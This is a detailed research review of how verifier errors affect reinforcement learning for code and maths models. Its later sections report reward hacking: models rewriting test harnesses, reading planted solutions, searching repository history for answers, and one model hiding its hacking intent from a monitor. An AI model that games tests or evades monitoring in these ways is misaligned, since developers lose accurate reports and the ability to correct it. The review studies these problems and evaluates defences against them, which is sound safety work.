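How much a verifier's mistakes harm the policy depends on how often they happen and whether they are random. If they are random, every correct program has the same chance of failing and every wrong program has the same chance of passing, independently for each rollout. A flaky test behaves roughly like this. Many errors are not random. For example, HumanEval's tests pass the faulty list function every time the policy writes it.

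### Why J sets the direction of learning

Rad and colleagues worked out how random errors affect the advantages in GRPO. Here, w is the share of the policy's programs for a task that are wrong, and FP and FN are the verifier's false-positive and false-negative rates.

1. The verifier passes a correct program with probability 1 − FN and a wrong one with probability FP. The overall pass rate is q = (1 − w) × (1 − FN) + w × FP.
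2. GRPO subtracts q from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, σ = √(q × (1 − q)). The average advantage of a correct program is therefore (1 − FN − q)/σ, which simplifies to J × w/σ. For a wrong program it is (FP − q)/σ, or −J × (1 − w)/σ.
3. Subtracting the second from the first gives the gap between correct and wrong programs:

gap in average advantage = J / σ

Since σ is positive, the sign of J determines the direction of learning. If J is above 0, training makes correct programs more likely and wrong ones less likely. If J is 0, correct and wrong programs get the same average advantage, and learning stalls. If J is below 0, training makes wrong programs more likely.

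On a task where half the programs are wrong, a perfect verifier gives J = 1, q = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, so the gap is 2.0. If both error rates are 20%, J falls to 0.6 while q and σ stay the same, so the gap falls to 1.2. The policy still moves in the right direction, but each update separates correct from wrong programs only 60% as strongly.

The gap also depends on task difficulty, because σ changes with the pass rate. The table shows the formula's results for three imperfect verifiers with the same J.

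| Verifier | J | 10% of programs correct | 50% correct | 90% correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 3.33 | 2.00 | 3.33 |
| 20% false positives, 20% false negatives | 0.6 | 1.37 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| 40% false positives only | 0.6 | 1.20 | 1.31 | 2.53 |
| 40% false negatives only | 0.6 | 2.53 | 1.31 | 1.20 |

On hard tasks, false positives do more damage than false negatives because undeserved passes outnumber the few deserved ones. On easy tasks, false negatives do more damage. These values hold for very large groups. In groups of eight, the bottom two entries in the 10% column would be closer together, at about 1.1 and 1.5, because a verifier that fails 40% of correct programs leaves most groups on a hard task with no passes.

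Besides assuming that errors are random, Rad and colleagues' derivation treats each task separately and sorts the possible answers into a few recurring types, some correct and some wrong. It also assumes that the policy writes a correct program at least occasionally, that the rollouts come from the current policy, that there is no penalty for moving away from a reference model, and that each update is small, in which case clipping makes almost no difference.

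### Random errors in code training

To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 10,239 Python problems. They ran each generated program on its tests and then reversed some of the verdicts at random. The training included no penalty for moving away from the starting model. The table shows the share of 594 held-out problems that the model solved on the first attempt after 1,410 training steps, averaged over five runs. Before training, it solved about 12.8%.

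| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The results match the predicted directions. With J at 0, the policy hardly changed, and with J only slightly below 0, it lost nearly all its ability. Rad and colleagues suspect that a limit on answer length contributed to this collapse, along with the reversed verdicts. A policy that is getting worse may write longer answers, and their software gave a 0 to any answer over the limit, which would have lowered J further.

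At J = 0.3, false positives harmed training more than false negatives did. The formula gives the same ranking for a policy that solves only about 13% of its problems. Rad and colleagues instead link the result to how quickly the last errors disappear late in training. But by that part of their analysis, the verifier without false negatives should have done better, and it did worse here. That part also describes a policy that is nearly always right, whereas this one solved at most a fifth of the problems.

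### Whether noise only slows learning

Rad and colleagues predict that, as long as J is above 0, mistaken verdicts slow training but the share of wrong programs on the training tasks still keeps falling toward zero, as it would with a perfect verifier. They estimate that training takes about twice as many steps with a J of 0.5 as with a perfect verifier.

False negatives can slow training far more near the end. Without them, the remaining share of wrong programs eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t², where t is the number of training steps, but with any false negatives it shrinks in proportion to 1/t. Cutting the remaining errors to a hundredth then takes 100 times as many steps instead of 10 times as many. A developer with a fixed budget would find it hard to tell such slow learning from a lower limit on the model's accuracy.

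The code runs do not show whether noise only slows training or also lowers the final result. No noisy run had caught up with the clean one after 1,410 steps, and Rad and colleagues say they are agnostic about where the runs would have ended. In the abstract of the version they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, they still write that noise "primarily rescales convergence time".

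El Mansouri and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, reach the opposite conclusion, proving that corrupted rewards lead to a strictly worse policy. In their experiments, according to Gupta and Joshi, randomly reversing rewards lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Those runs had a fixed length, a penalty for moving away from the reference model, and no clipping. Restoring clipping in a short test raised the score with noisy rewards by about 6 points, so the training setup probably caused part of the loss.

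Rad and colleagues show that when training penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model, the policy stops changing once the effects of the reward and the penalty balance. A noisier verifier weakens the effect of the reward, so the policy stops closer to where it began, and more steps do not help. The conclusion that noise affects the rate of learning but not its outcome ("rate, not fate") therefore applies only to training without such a penalty, and many systems use one.

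### Errors in one test, one rollout or a whole group

Real errors often come in clusters. A broken sandbox can fail every rollout in a group, while an unlucky timeout affects only one. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) compares four patterns of random error on MBPP. Each task has three tests, and the reward is the share of tests passed, so the feedback is not strictly pass-or-fail. Answers without a code block get −0.25, and the noise never changes that score.

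The table shows the highest score each policy reached on 90 held-out problems when the chance of a reversal was 10%. Plesner and colleagues always scored the policies with the real tests.

| What the noise reverses together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All results for the whole group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test's results for the whole group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
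| All results for one rollout | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| One test's result for one rollout | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Reversing the verdicts for a whole group lowered the score by at most 1.4 points, while reversing them for single rollouts lowered it by 3 to 5. Any given result was equally likely to be wrong in both cases. Most of these settings were run only once or twice, but the pattern is the same for both models.

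The arithmetic of GRPO suggests why. Reversing every reward in a group reverses the sign of every advantage but leaves its size unchanged. If this happens with probability e, the average advantage is 1 − 2e times the correct one, so it keeps the correct sign as long as e is below 50%. If all eight rollouts in a group are correct, reversing every verdict leaves the rewards equal and produces no update, but reversing a single pass-or-fail verdict gives that correct program an advantage of −2.65. Such groups become more common as the policy improves, so independent errors add a lot of random movement to the policy late in training. Plesner and colleagues make only the first part of this argument, and they caution that the algebra does not prove which pattern of errors trains a better policy.

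They studied whole-group reversals most closely, with three to six runs per setting for Qwen3 8B. Averaged over the same two late checkpoints in every run, scores fell by less than 1 point at every reversal rate up to 20%, by 1.4 points at 25% and by 2.0 points at 30%. The best scores fell by 8 points at 40% and by 30 points at 50%. At 50%, the tests carry no information on average, but the policy improved on its starting score of 0.487, at least partly because the penalty for missing code kept working.

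Plesner and colleagues interpret these numbers more cautiously in the September 2026 version of their paper than in the April version, which others cite as showing that training tolerates error rates of up to 15%. They now state that their results do not establish a general tolerance threshold. The 95% interval for the effect of a 20% error rate runs from a gain of 1.8 points to a loss of 2.9, and it doesn't include the uncertainty from having only 90 problems.

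They also withdraw a comparison between false positives and false negatives. In that experiment, one random decision turned all the passes in a group into fails, and a separate one turned all the fails into passes. When only one happened, every reward in the group was the same and the policy learned nothing. Swapping the two error rates therefore didn't change what the policy learned, apart from a small effect of the missing-code penalty, so the experiment could not show which kind of error is worse.

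Results varied much more when the errors came from real critics instead of being random. Plesner and colleagues had a language model predict whether each test would pass and used its predictions as the reward. The policy's best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. Using the actual tests gave 0.900. Both judges recognised more than 90% of the passing results, but the smaller one had lower precision. The policy trained with the smaller judge peaked after about 40 steps, then declined while the judge's scores kept rising. Each judge was used in only one run and judged a different policy's programs, so the comparison cannot establish that the judges' accuracy caused the difference.

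### Whether more computing closes the gap

Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether more training compute can compensate for noise, as it should if noise only slows learning. Their ICML workshop paper, *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, used two small Qwen2.5 models and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rather than code. The researchers swapped "correct" and "wrong" verdicts at rates between 0% and 50% and generated 8, 16 or 32 rollouts per problem. More rollouts raised accuracy at every error rate but did not eliminate the losses from noise.

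According to the curve fitted to the larger model's results, accuracy is only about 1 point lower than with a perfect verifier when both error rates are 30%. It is 18 points lower at 40% and 42 points lower at 50%. Doubling the rollouts adds 3.4 points, so making up the 18-point loss at 40% would take about five doublings, or 32 times as many rollouts, if the trend continued that far.

The curve has no term that lets the benefit of extra rollouts vary with the error rate, so it can't show whether the gap narrows. In an additional experiment with 4 to 64 rollouts, the larger model did better with 30% errors and 64 rollouts than with a perfect verifier and 4 rollouts. More rollouts can therefore make up for a noisy verifier, but here it took 16 times as many, and they would have brought a larger gain with a better verifier.

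This is weaker evidence against the theory than Mitsuhashi and colleagues suggest. Their training included a small penalty for moving away from the starting model, and with such a penalty Rad and colleagues also predict a lasting gap. Mitsuhashi and colleagues varied the number of rollouts, but the prediction is about the number of steps. They stopped after one pass through the problems because rewards had levelled off in earlier trials, but they also report that noisy runs needed considerably more steps to reach their final level. They ran each setting only once.

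Mitsuhashi and colleagues also conclude that false negatives do more harm than false positives, the reverse of the result on code. Their fitted curves do not clearly support this. For the larger model, the curve predicts that a false-negative rate of 27%, with no false positives, would raise accuracy by about 8 points over a perfect verifier. A false-positive rate of 30% would raise it about as much. Such a large gain from worse verdicts is implausible and may result from the curve's simple shape. For the smaller model, false positives do more harm, with a loss of 14 points at a rate of 50%, compared with 10 for false negatives.

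### Tests with the same holes every time

Random errors partly cancel out over many rollouts, but a gap in a test suite repeatedly rewards the same wrong program. Suppose three programs in a group of eight are correct, one is the faulty list function, and the other four fail. With a perfect verifier, the faulty function would have an advantage of −0.77. With HumanEval's tests, its advantage is +1.00, the same as that of each correct program, so training makes the faulty function more likely along with the three correct ones.

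Rad and colleagues show that, among the types of answer the verifier rewards equally, training gradually concentrates on whichever was most common at the start. If the most common passing program for a task is initially a wrong one, their theory suggests that a long enough run should converge on it.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured how such holes affect training. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 MBPP tasks in two sets of runs that differed only in their tests. One set used the original tests, about three per task, and the other used the extra tests from MBPP+, about 105 per task. Each set had five runs of 400 steps, and Zhang had registered the main comparison in advance.

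On 292 held-out tasks scored with the extra tests, the policy trained on the stronger tests finished 0.20 percentage points ahead. The 90% interval runs from 0.42 points behind to 0.74 ahead. Rajan's figure of 0.20 points comes from this experiment.

The original tests rewarded many wrong programs. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, and confirmed that 47.57% were wrong. The 95% interval is wide, from 36.4% to 60.5%, because the programs come from a limited number of tasks. In the other cases, the extra tests rejected correct code, used inputs that the task rules out, required a convention that the task didn't state, or timed out. The confirmed share was 68.84% at first and fell as Zhang found more faults in the extra tests. For two other small models, from DeepSeek and Meta, the shares were 45.37% and 62.78%.

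The policy seems to have kept its old mistakes without learning new ones. False positives made up about 15% of the rewarded programs at both the start and the end of training, and their share did not grow when training continued to 800 steps. The untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program. When Zhang kept only their samples that passed the original tests, on 9 of the 11 tasks examined the typical wrong output was at least as common as it was after training.

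This is partly because most groups with a passing program had at least one that was correct, so correct programs gained probability along with the wrong ones. Every passing program was a false positive in only about 12% of those groups. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points without a measurable loss on new tasks.

The result has a narrow scope. Training raised held-out scores by only about 2 points, and the data cannot exclude a loss of 0.75 points, which would be about a third of that gain. The experiment also compares leaky tests with tests that reject some correct programs, not with a perfect verifier. On the 47 held-out MBPP tasks whose original tests leak, the policy trained on stronger tests was 1.60 points ahead, compared with 0.03 on the other 81. However, Zhang found this difference only after looking at the data, five tasks account for most of it, and it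 did not clearly recur in the other models.

A check that took little compute predicted where the false positives would appear. Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the model before training and, among those that passed the original tests, measured the share that failed the extra tests. The rank correlation between this share and the false positives during training was 0.80. On the 77 tasks the check flagged, 45.9% of the rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks. Gupta and Joshi note that repairing the 18 worst test suites removes about half of the false positives, so a developer need not rewrite every suite.

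### Wrong answers in the answer key

Recurring errors can do more harm when the verifier is more likely to pass a wrong answer than the correct one. Gupta and Joshi describe a mathematics experiment from Zhu and Kang's *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026). Zhu and Kang replaced reference answers with wrong answers that the model had given. The verifier then passed the model's usual mistake and failed the correct answer, which makes J negative on that problem. Average accuracy over five benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

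In code, the equivalent is a faulty reference solution. Tests generated from it pass programs that share its mistake and fail programs that avoid it. A leaky test usually passes correct programs too, so J on that task is 0 at worst. This may be why Zhang found so little damage.

Recurring false negatives also harm training. Gupta and Joshi report that mathematics checkers often reject correct answers written in an unexpected format. In experiments with the TinyV verifier, which rechecks rejected answers, correcting these errors raised average accuracy from 51.82% to 54.46%. Left uncorrected, the errors slowed early learning and lowered the final result. An unfair repository test could have a more serious effect, since the policy may learn nothing from the task until it happens to match the details the test requires.

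### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows the error rates, it is possible to adjust the training instead of the verifier. Under random errors, the average reward is FP for a wrong program and FP + J for a correct one. The *backward correction* undoes this:

corrected reward = (reward − FP) / J

When both error rates are 20%, the corrected reward is 1.33 for a pass and −0.33 for a fail. A correct program passes 80% of the time, so its average corrected reward is 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33, which is 1. A wrong program's average is 0. These averages match the rewards a perfect verifier would give.

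The correction restores the average but not the information lost in each verdict. When J is 0.1, dividing by J multiplies every difference between rewards by ten, including differences caused by errors. When J is 0, no correction is possible. GRPO's advantage calculation would cancel the correction's shift and scaling, so the correction must be applied after that calculation.

Gupta and Joshi describe a second method, the *forward correction*, from Cai and colleagues' *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025). It needs only the false-negative rate. For example, each pass could get a weight of FN and each fail a weight of FN − 1. With both error rates at 20%, these are 0.2 and −0.8. A correct program then averages 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, and a wrong one averages 0.2 × 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.8 = −0.6, or −J. Training therefore makes wrong programs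 less likely and, on average, leaves correct ones alone. The false-positive rate affects how strongly training discourages wrong programs, but it does not appear in the weights.

Both methods need an estimate of the error rates. Cai and colleagues estimate the false-negative rate during training by sending about 10% of the rejected answers to a small second verifier. El Mansouri and colleagues measure how often a reward model errs on a set of answers with known labels. For code, either approach needs a judge of correctness more reliable than the tests, at least for a sample of programs. The estimate becomes outdated if the verifier's error rates change as the policy improves.

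| Correction | Type of error | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, forward | Artificial false negatives tied to the answer's format | 31.2, compared with 20.4 uncorrected |
| Cai and colleagues | A real rule-based checker | Gain of 1.2 to 2.8 points |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Real reward models, on mathematics | Gain of up to 6.7 points |
| Forward correction, tested by Zhu and Kang | Wrong reference answers taken from the model's own mistakes | Failed, even with the true error rates |

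El Mansouri and colleagues also tested their method on code, reversing the results of program execution at known rates. In these controlled tests on mathematics and code, the correction made up for the damage from noise. For some models, including Llama-3.2-1B, training with the correction did better than training with clean rewards. The errors were random by design, so the tests show that the method works when its assumptions hold.

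The formulas assume that all correct answers have the same chance of failing and all wrong answers the same chance of passing. The last row of the table shows what happens when this isn't true. An overall error rate doesn't show which tasks have a wrong reference or which wrong programs pass. If a test suite passes the faulty list function every time and rejects every other wrong program, both corrections still treat the faulty function exactly like a correct one.

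### How the findings fit together

Gupta and Joshi concluded in their October 2026 survey, which covers most of the studies above, that the kind of error matters more than its frequency. The evidence that an imperfect verifier is good enough comes from verdicts reversed at random, while the evidence that noisy data is destructive comes from answer keys that repeat the model's own mistakes. Most of the remaining disagreement about random errors comes from differences in the length of training and in the penalties that keep the policy near its starting point.

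The effect of mistaken verdicts also depends on the model. *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (2025), a mathematics study that Gupta and Joshi cite, found that Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.02% on the MATH-500 benchmark when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 75.85% when none were. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed. J was 0.4 in the Llama run, so the theory predicts slower learning, not collapse.

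Models can also improve when J is 0. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards, and its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama models gained little or got worse. Part of the explanation may be that the Qwen model had seen the problems before. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete the text of 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Researchers also suspect that clipping contributes by favouring what a model already tends to do, but they have not settled the matter. Gains on benchmarks older than the model are therefore weak evidence that it can learn from a poor verifier. On code, Rad and colleagues' policy gained only 0.6 points when J was 0.

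Researchers also disagree about which error a developer should reduce first. The April version of the paper by Plesner and colleagues recommended high precision, Rad and colleagues recommend maximising J, and Mitsuhashi and colleagues recommend reducing false negatives. Gupta and Joshi conclude that false positives do more harm at equal J, but their evidence is mainly the one code experiment, where the policy failed most of its tasks. The formula J/σ predicts more harm from false positives on hard tasks but more from false negatives on easy ones. If this holds in practice, reducing false positives should matter most early in training or on difficult tasks, and reducing false negatives should matter more once the policy usually succeeds.

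The evidence comes from a narrow set of conditions. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most used mathematics problems. Gupta and Joshi found no training study of how verifier errors affect agents that work on whole repositories. They recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, because a verifier's accuracy on a fixed set of answers predicts only roughly how well it will train a policy. In one comparison they cite, judges that were at most 81% accurate left the policy worse than before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. On an even mix of correct and wrong answers, 81% accuracy corresponds to a J of about 0.6, which should be more than enough to improve the policy if the errors are random.

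## Programs that pass the checker without solving the task

Random errors largely cancel over many rollouts, because training cannot teach the policy to reproduce them. But if a trick passes every time, each pass makes the policy more likely to use it again, so the verifier's false-positive rate rises during training even though nobody has changed the verifier. Researchers call this reward hacking.

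GRPO reinforces a trick most strongly on tasks the policy cannot solve. If one rollout in eight uses the trick and the other seven fail, the trick's advantage is +2.65, the same as a lone correct program would get. If four of the other seven are correct, the advantage is +0.77.

The leaky tests in Zhang's experiment also passed the same wrong programs every time, yet they did little measurable harm. One likely reason is that each leak let through particular wrong answers to a single task, whereas a trick such as rewriting the tests works on every task, so every training batch can reinforce it.

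### Delay, plateau or collapse

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted faults in an otherwise perfect verifier and used it to train two models. The task was to add and subtract several decimal numbers, for example 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Exact answers are easy to compute, so the researchers could track each model's real accuracy throughout training. Before training, one model solved about a fifth of the problems and the other about a sixth. The table shows the share of 500 new problems each model solved at the first attempt after 500 training steps.

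| Fault in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes half of all wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Fails half of all correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Fails correct answers in a common mathematical format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Passes any answer within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
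| Passes any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, although OLMo's 80.0% shows that a delay can reduce final performance when training stops at a fixed step. Recurring false negatives also caused only a delay, because the policy can learn to avoid them. In an extreme test, the verifier failed every correct answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to write answers that the language detector misidentified.

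Recurring false positives harmed training far more. With the verifier that accepted near misses, the false-positive rate approached 100% by about step 50. Nearly every rollout then passed, so the policy had little left to learn from, and its accuracy levelled off.

"Certainly" and "python" triggered the same kind of fault, but the results were very different. The policy started its answer with "Certainly" and still did most of the arithmetic correctly, but with "python" it wrote text that looked like a program and then made up the program's output. Training reinforced the whole way of answering that came with each word, which for "python" meant no longer doing the arithmetic.

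Egashira and colleagues measure this effect with a trigger's *conditional advantage*. They take the untrained model's answers, calculate each answer's advantage as a perfect verifier would score it, and average this over the answers that contain the trigger. A positive value means that answers with the trigger tend to be better than the others. They then trained OLMo separately on each of 51 three-word triggers, including these four:

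| Trigger | Share of answers containing it before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Triggers that correlate with correct work lead to a plateau, whether they start out common or fairly rare. For triggers that correlate with poor work, the outcome depends heavily on how common they are at the start. "Let me verify" was rare enough that correct answers displaced it. "Reason step by" was about twice as common, and the policy ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering.

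The error rate at the start of training is therefore a poor predictor of the outcome. Accepting near misses on only one side of the correct answer halves the range of wrong answers that pass, but it led to worse results than accepting them on both sides, especially for OLMo. The same fault can also be harmless for another policy. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so it learned as if the verifier were perfect. The policies also did not exploit the fault when the verifier wrongly passed "python" only half the time.

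Arithmetic with planted trigger words is very different from programming, but real critics have similar weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy trained with a language model as judge. The judge accepted a stock opening phrase on its own, and 94% of the policy's outputs shrank to that one phrase.

### Hacking that fails, recedes and returns

A policy has three main ways to pass a code checker without solving the task. It can alter the check, find the answer in its environment, or fit its program to the tests it can see. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) studied the first. They trained Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B on medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a programming-practice site. The reward was 0.5 for a program that compiled and a further 3 if it passed every test. Both models could rewrite the function that ran the tests, but no prompt suggested doing so.

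In roughly the first 10 steps, many rollouts rewrote the tests, but the new tests still contained real checks, which the policy's own programs failed. Over the next 15 steps or so, rewriting became less common and the policy tried to solve the problems, with little success. After about step 25, rewriting returned with tests that no program could fail, and it soon dominated. The pattern appeared with five random seeds for each model.

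The decline in rewrites follows from the rewards, without any strategy by the policy. A failed rewrite earned no more than a failed honest attempt, so training did not favour it, while the occasional correct program had a high advantage. The return of rewrites also follows from how GRPO calculates advantage, because a successful rewrite gets a large advantage when almost everything else in its group fails.

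Wu and Tang tested this explanation by changing how often genuine attempts at the task earned a reward. When given easy and medium problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never returned to hacking, though Llama, which solved fewer, still did. They also limited how many correct programs could contribute to each update, and hacking returned sooner when the limit was lower.

Learning to hack the tests kept the models from gaining skills they would otherwise have gained. By the end of training, Phi-4-mini rewrote the tests on 99.9% of new problems. When it could not rewrite them, it solved 1.2% of the problems, while the same model trained without access to the tests solved 15.2%.

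*Kevin* (2025), a project that trained models to write fast code for graphics processors, found a similar link between a task's difficulty and programs that pass without solving it. A small model often called the existing implementation instead of writing its own. Since real attempts usually failed, these programs were probably the only ones in their groups to earn a reward. The developers switched to a stronger model, but it sometimes rewrote only the simple operations and left those that needed more computation to the existing library. The developers then gave a reward of 0 to any program that used the library's operators.

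### A hacking habit from a few training examples

A model may be prepared to hack before reinforcement learning begins. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a number game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model receives the problem in one file and the test in another, and it can edit both. A separate check against the original problem, not used in training, shows whether a passing answer is genuine.

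Two of eight models trained with reinforcement learning alone learned to cheat. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned the other six on 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, then repeated the reinforcement learning. They had kept every solution that passed its test, as developers often do. About 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200, passed because o4-mini had cheated, for instance when it could not find a solution.

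Two of the fine-tuned models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, then hacked in 80% to 90% of rollouts at their peak. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. This resistance can depend on the share of bad examples in the fine-tuning data. In another experiment with 2,000 fine-tuning examples, Llama-3.2-3B reached a hacking rate of about 80% when 100 of them (5%) were hacks. Raising the share to 10% or 20% only made it reach that rate sooner.

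The examples also influenced which trick a model used. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always altered the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to hack without any examples, changed the problem instead, so that the target matched an answer it could compute.

The trained models also exploited tests in ordinary programming tasks. Khalifa and colleagues gave them HumanEval tasks with up to three visible tests and looked for programs that copied expected values or otherwise fitted only those tests. Among programs that passed the visible tests, the share of these hacks rose from 4% before any training to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A language model classified the programs, and its agreement with human labels was moderate to substantial, so the size of the increase is more convincing than the exact percentages. The models seem to have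 learned something broader than the hacks they practised in training, since those involved altering the problem or the test rather than fitting visible tests.

### How often current models cheat

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, June 2025) reported that leading models from several developers exploited bugs in METR's scoring code. When asked, the models disavowed such strategies, so misunderstanding the task does not explain the behaviour.

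In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (August 2026) measured how often newer models take an answer left within reach. They added a folder containing the reference solution and the tests to each of 89 command-line and programming tasks. Monitoring software recorded every access to these files, so nobody had to interpret an agent's behaviour. The table shows the share of runs in which each model used the files, under five kinds of instruction.

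| Model | No warning | Told to avoid unintended solutions | Told that answers may have leaked | Told not to open solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

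The figures for runs without a warning are hard to interpret because a note in the folder described its contents but did not forbid reading them. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the work without it. The second column is a better guide, since a developer can always tell a model not to cheat but rarely knows which loophole to name. Its rates still leave out any trick that did not involve the folder.

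In *Coding or Cheating?* (November 2026), Gui studied whether models look for an answer when none is available. Nine models planned fixes for 20 difficult problems from three large projects, including the Linux kernel. They could not edit files or reach the internet, and Gui had removed later versions of the code from each project's history.

Nearly every model searched for the answer anyway. Some searched the project's history for the future fix, then the storage underneath that history, and finally the rest of the machine. In one run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote in its reasoning that the task looked like a benchmark and that the fix might still be in the repository. The exception was Claude Opus 4.8, whose only flagged search was on a task about a faulty build system, where inspecting installed packages is normal.

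Gui concludes that the models learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked answers. The Countdown-Code results make that plausible, but Gui could not test it without access to the models' training. The study reports only whether a behaviour appeared in any of three runs, so it doesn't show how often the behaviour occurred. It also counts some broad file searches that could have had an innocent purpose.

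The most favourable results for current models appeared in December 2026. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest cheating rates in a new test. The primary source, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, gives the share of runs in which agents cheated for 20 models, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Gray Swan gives 8.0% for Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon.

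These findings do not directly conflict, because the studies tested different behaviour and mostly different models. Roth and colleagues recorded the use of a planted answer, while Gui looked for attempts to find an answer that did not exist and tested no GPT models. Gray Swan defines cheating much more broadly. Faisal describes an agent that was asked to free disk space and deleted a file another team was still using, which is a serious fault but has little to do with passing a code checker.

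How often the same model hacks can also vary greatly between benchmarks. Roth and colleagues ran all the models in their table except Gemini on two other benchmarks. The four models hacked 78% to 100% of the tasks on ImpossibleBench, whose tests contradict the task description, but at most 2% on EvilGenie. GLM-5.2 hacked most often of the four with the planted folder but least often on ImpossibleBench.

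The December results therefore support only the claim that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat much less than most rivals on one broad test. They don't establish how much these models have improved on their predecessors, or how they behave on very hard problems. Gray Swan describes its tasks as ordinary, whereas Gui found more hacking on difficult tasks, as did Roth and colleagues.

### Defences tested during training

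The simplest defence is to keep the tests where the policy cannot edit them. The table compares this with three other defences that Wu and Tang tried during reinforcement learning. They measured hacking on new problems with editable tests, and problem-solving with protected tests.

| Training condition | Phi-4-mini, hacked | Phi-4-mini, solved | Llama-3.2-3B, hacked | Llama-3.2-3B, solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
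| Tests open to editing, no defence | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Blocking the internal shortcut signal while the policy writes | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Penalty from a judge model | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Lower reward when the shortcut signal is strong | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| Tests protected | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

The shortcut signal detects hacks from the policy's internal representations. Wu and Tang wrote pairs of sentences that differ mainly in whether the speaker takes an illegitimate shortcut, then averaged the difference between the policy's representations of the two sentences in each pair. A rollout is more likely to be a hack the more closely its representation matches this average difference. Reducing the reward of rollouts that matched it closely worked slightly better than a penalty based on Claude Haiku 4.5's judgment of whether each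 rollout exploited the checker.

Neither detector worked nearly as well as protecting the tests, and Wu and Tang acknowledge that restricting permissions is generally simpler. Detectors are more useful against tricks that permissions cannot prevent, such as exploiting the gaps in hidden tests that Rajan's audit found. But the policy may learn to evade a detector that affects its reward. Khalifa and colleagues cite an OpenAI study in which a model trained this way kept hacking while hiding its intention in its written reasoning.

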